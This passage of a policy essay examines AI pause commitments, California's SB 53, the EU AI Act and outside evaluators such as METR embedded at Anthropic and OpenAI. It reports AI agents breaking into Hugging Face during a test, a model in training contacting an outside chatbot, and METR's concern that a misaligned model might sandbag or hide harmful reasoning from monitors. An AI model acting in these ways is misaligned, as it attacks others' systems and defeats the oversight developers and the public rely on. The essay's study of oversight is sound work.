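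Verification is also difficult. An auditor has to know that the model it tested is the one the company is using. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested before its launch in 2023 was not identical to the one OpenAI released. A digital fingerprint of the weights could reveal a substitution, but the fingerprint changes every time the developer updates the model. Confirming that a company has stopped making progress is harder still. Its researchers might spend the pause improving their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when the pause ended, producing a sudden leap. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a pause that exempts it may still allow capabilities to advance.

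Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading company might exaggerate a danger to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would probably have to cooperate to raise a false alarm. They leave open what counts as failing a test and which other models are similar enough to stop. Those gaps matter because people agree on the general idea much more easily than they would on a particular model in the week before its launch. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

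The paper is less convincing on China. Alaga and Schuett doubted that Chinese companies would catch up during an American pause, partly because export controls limited their access to advanced chips and partly because they had less incentive to build frontier models. The second reason is weaker now. Any joint pause would now need either Chinese participation or a time limit short enough that China's absence would not matter.

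### "We must pace the frontier"

By the middle of 2026, people inside the companies were calling for something similar. A staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others.

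Thezvi complained in April that Anthropic's leaders blamed their policy change on a lack of political will but did little to create it. The essay answers part of that complaint, although it came seven months after the company gave up its commitment.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. Axios reported that President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only one it needed was a strong, smart president. Later that month he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press, although he also signed a voluntary safety accord with leading developers. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue.

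Amodei and Altman were in effect saying that they would prefer everyone to slow down. But the two-firm model assumes that both firms have this preference, and they still race. Evaluators inside each company could help with monitoring, and might eventually do the work of Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor. However, a pledge to admit evaluators does not oblige a company to stop when a competitor stops. Altman and Brockman's later proposal for industry-wide capability limits comes closer to a common trigger, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits.

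### Stopping while the race goes on

The pauses of 2026 are the best available evidence on whether a company can pause without its competitors, and they show that companies sometimes do. OpenAI halted the RL training of its latest models for two weeks, later stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and held back a planned release. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both did so while the leading companies' revenues were rising and new models were coming out almost every month.

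The two companies' pauses give less reason to expect that a promise to pause would survive competition. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had good reason to expect that another incident would seriously harm it, through lost customers and official investigations. The two-firm model predicts that a company in that position will pause out of self-interest, even without a commitment. Some of the two companies' pauses probably overlapped in August, but each company was responding mainly to incidents involving its own models.

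The stops were also short and partial. A company with a lead of several months can lose eleven days without falling behind, and smaller training runs, safety work and sales of existing models mostly continued. Anthropic's defenders were worried about a halt that might last for years while the company tried to secure its models against foreign intelligence services. The stops in 2026 suggest that a leading developer can stop alone for days or weeks without losing its place, but none lasted long enough to show what happens in a longer halt.

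Thezvi wrote in April that he had more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. He also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company. A few weeks without some of its training environments probably does not meet that condition.

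## What can laws and outside reviewers add?

A law could make competing developers keep the same promise at the same time, and an outside reviewer could tell the public whether they had kept it. The arrangements in place by late 2026 do much less. California has a transparency law, and the European Union has its AI Act and a Code of Practice on how to comply with it. Six American companies have signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Of these, only the European rules include a power to take a model off the market.

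| | Can it force a stop? | Can it punish a broken promise? | Does it protect dissenters? | What does it make public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | Yes, staff who work on severe risks | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for models supplied in the EU | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | Summaries, where they are needed to reduce risk |
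| White House accord | No | No | No legal protection | Nothing that a court could compel |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Only by exposing it | No | Evaluators' findings, often with redactions |

### California's law on keeping one's word

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

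The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, using outside assessors, and reviewing the evidence before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. But the act does not set the thresholds or require a developer to stop when a model crosses one, so a company could comply with a framework that contained no pause trigger.

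If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue over the breach, and the act gives no official the power to halt a training run or a release. The penalty is also small for these companies. One with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If delaying a model for a week cost that company 1% of the week's sales, it would lose about $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum penalty for one violation. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to disclose internal documents, which could worry its managers more than the fine.

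The act gives the state information it would otherwise lack. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public sees little of this, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

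Some serious incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. Most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but no injuries have been reported. The attack would still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have to judge that first, since it had the evidence.

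The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early opportunity to enforce the act, but the attorney general's office would not tell a reporter whether it was investigating. A penalty requires a lawsuit, which the public would normally hear about, but an investigation can stay private for much longer.

### Why a vague promise is safer to publish

Suppose two developers each test their models every four months. The first has promised to test every three months, and the second has promised to test "regularly". Only the first has broken its framework and risks a penalty, so its lawyers would sensibly advise it to copy the second company's wording.

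SB 53 therefore makes precise promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company. If the act had applied in 2024, the attorney general could have used Anthropic's admission that it finished a set of evaluations three days late as evidence of a violation.

The act does limit vagueness somewhat. A framework must address all ten subjects, and a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that promised "rigorous" testing and did almost none could be breaking that rule, but the word still leaves it much more room to decide how much testing to do than a number would.

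A developer that is about to break a precise rule can also weaken the rule first. If it materially changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like the one Anthropic made to its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 would satisfy this requirement if the company gave its reasons in time.

The developers that made the most exact commitments now have the most reason to regret them. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying what every framework must contain, such as a maximum interval between tests, or by treating small lapses more leniently when companies report them promptly.

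### Whom the law protects

SB 53 does more to protect dissenters than to stop models. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them.

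Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors receive the disclosures and the company's responses at least quarterly, but a director or officer accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report about themselves.

Employees who sue must first show that protected reporting more likely than not contributed to their punishment. If they do, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence.

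This protection depends on whom the employee tells. The act covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. It might therefore have covered some of the internal warnings from the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, but it would not have protected them for telling METR the same things. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns.

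The special protection also leaves out engineers whose jobs do not involve severe risks, even if they discover one. California's general whistleblower law still applies to them, but it covers reports of illegal conduct, so an engineer who reports that a lawful launch is reckless may have no protection.

### What Europe can order

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers to public health and safety, among other things. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused, but the act's duties apply to all four.

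Under the code, a developer must define in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept. It then assesses the model, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead with developing, supplying or using it only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce the risks or hold the model back, and it may have to withdraw a model already on the market.

This is an argument-based trigger with the burden of proof on showing safety. It is broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own rule. The code's weakness is that the developer still decides what is acceptable, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to choose a generous limit. But the company must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office, whose staff gain nothing from the launch.

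The European Commission has been able to enforce the act against these developers since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's supply in the EU or require its withdrawal or recall. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

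These powers are new, and the Commission can request information without announcing it, so outsiders may not hear of its first steps. The powers are also poorly suited to some of the dangers that appeared in 2026. A recall removes a product from the market, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test, or a model still in training from contacting an outside chatbot in September.

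### Two more states and an accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53, but it shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and creates a state office to oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments, negotiated with the governor, removed that ban, so neither state's law contains a real pause trigger.

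Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. California requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require an audit. Regular audits could reveal violations that the state would otherwise learn about only from the company or a whistleblower.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, calls for companies to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and no statute makes its terms binding, so a company that ignored them would face no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also quotes him praising AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

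The accord may still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised to admit an auditor will find it embarrassing to refuse one. But the accord lets the company choose the auditor and decide what the auditor may see.

### What METR found when Anthropic let it look

Anthropic had already shown what an outside review can add, though no law required one. In 2025 it gave METR the full text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm because the report's argument depended on them. Among other things, METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents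 behind it.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic revised its report, so the public can see only some of what the review achieved.

The remaining disagreements were about substance. Anthropic doubted that a misaligned Opus 4 would pretend to be less capable, but METR replied that the model might do so to mislead researchers about future trends, or to wait for a better opportunity to do harm. METR also thought that Opus 4 could do simple harmful reasoning without writing it down. Despite these disagreements, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion.

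METR also checked the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It found the redactions small and reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some missing evidence about how much more computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. An outside reviewer can thus tell readers whether the passages they cannot see matter.

Later reviews were more critical. When METR assessed the February 2026 risk report, it found that a staff survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

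In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR had seen a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's strictest duties begin only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

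The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. METR's review of the February report also came late, on 8 May, after Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the report didn't cover. Reviews like these can correct the record and improve the next report, but they can't delay a launch that has already happened. METR does test some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to its list of publications.

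Anthropic's policy now requires outside review of some heavily redacted reports, and whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust demands it, with a 30-day comment period. But the main risk reports cover models already in use, so severe criticism would normally arrive while customers were using the model.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 could shorten this delay. With access comparable to an employee's, they could follow training as it happens and might notice a problem months before it appeared in a report.

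Negotiations over what evaluators could publish were difficult. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

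Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic may remove narrowly defined kinds of information from their reports but cannot veto their findings. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

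OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their work is narrower, as thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access close to an employee's; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited access; needs approval to publish |
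| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model tests and attacks on safeguards | Early stage, with limited access and publication rights |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports, with confidential material removed |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Chooses its priorities within that run; a wider study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
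| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, its staff can talk to OpenAI's employees but may publish what they learn that way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The public might therefore learn that a question went unanswered without learning what prompted it.

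Thezvi welcomed the agreements and thought the four organisations were good choices, but argued that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access. The evaluators cannot access OpenAI's internal chat system, and only some employees may speak to them. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled hearing outside evaluators negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and in early 2027 Transluce may examine how test results affect release decisions.

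The rights described in these accounts would let evaluators examine and publish, but not delay a training run or a launch. Evaluators may still influence the timing informally, because a manager who knows that METR will publicly describe an ignored warning has a reason to deal with the warning first. This works only if METR can see the warning and publish soon enough for someone to act on it.

### Who pays the reviewers, and who lets them in

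Reviewers can depend on a developer for money, access or both. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on philanthropy and public bodies. A developer therefore can't threaten to cut METR's budget. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

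Accenture, by contrast, has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. An Accenture employee might still report a serious problem, but doing so could cost the firm much more than the evaluation contract.

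Even an organisation with its own money depends on the developer for access, which is a subtler form of dependence. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after its current review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with an organisation new to the work, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid needless disputes and perhaps to withhold criticism it should make. METR already has broad access, but Anthropic could end it because no law requires the company to provide it.

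Developers can exploit this more easily when few organisations are competent to do the work. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers even with its new funding. Much of the relevant expertise comes from the companies under examination. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. An older METR statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

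### Should an outsider be able to say no?

The usual objection to giving outside reviewers a veto is that they know less about the model than its developer does. The developer's staff have watched it through months of training, while an outsider may see selected records for six weeks. The reviewer also loses nothing from a delay but would take much of the blame for approving a dangerous model, and so might refuse whenever the evidence was unclear.

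Auditing offers a partial answer. A company's accountants know its business better than its auditors do, but the auditors only have to decide whether the company's evidence supports its claims. If the company cannot produce the evidence, they can withhold a clean opinion without proving fraud. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR similarly faulted Anthropic's evidence without having to show that automated research was dangerous.

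An auditor's refusal to sign a company's accounts has force because outside rules attach consequences to it. American stock market regulators require listed companies to file audited accounts, so a company cannot simply ignore the refusal. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank regulators can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, whereas METR's evaluators at Anthropic have no regulator to back them.

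The history of accounting also suggests that money can compromise outside reviewers. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other work than for the audit. Enron collapsed the following year, and Congress then banned auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the same clients. Faculty's position at Anthropic would be hard to defend under a similar rule.

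A limited power to delay would answer much of the objection about knowledge. A reviewer who found that the evidence did not support a safety claim could hold a launch for up to 30 days, after which a regulator would have to extend the hold or let it lapse. If the reviewer wrongly objected to one safe launch in ten, a company with ten safe launches a year would lose about 30 days to false alarms, in total across its products. This is a real drawback, but OpenAI's own managers delayed its largest training run for much of August 2026 because they thought the delay was worthwhile.

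The reviewer would need to see the evidence before the launch and have enough time to understand it. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the first condition. Allowing enough time is harder when new models appear every month or two, and a developer that wanted to avoid a hold could deliver the documents the night before the launch.
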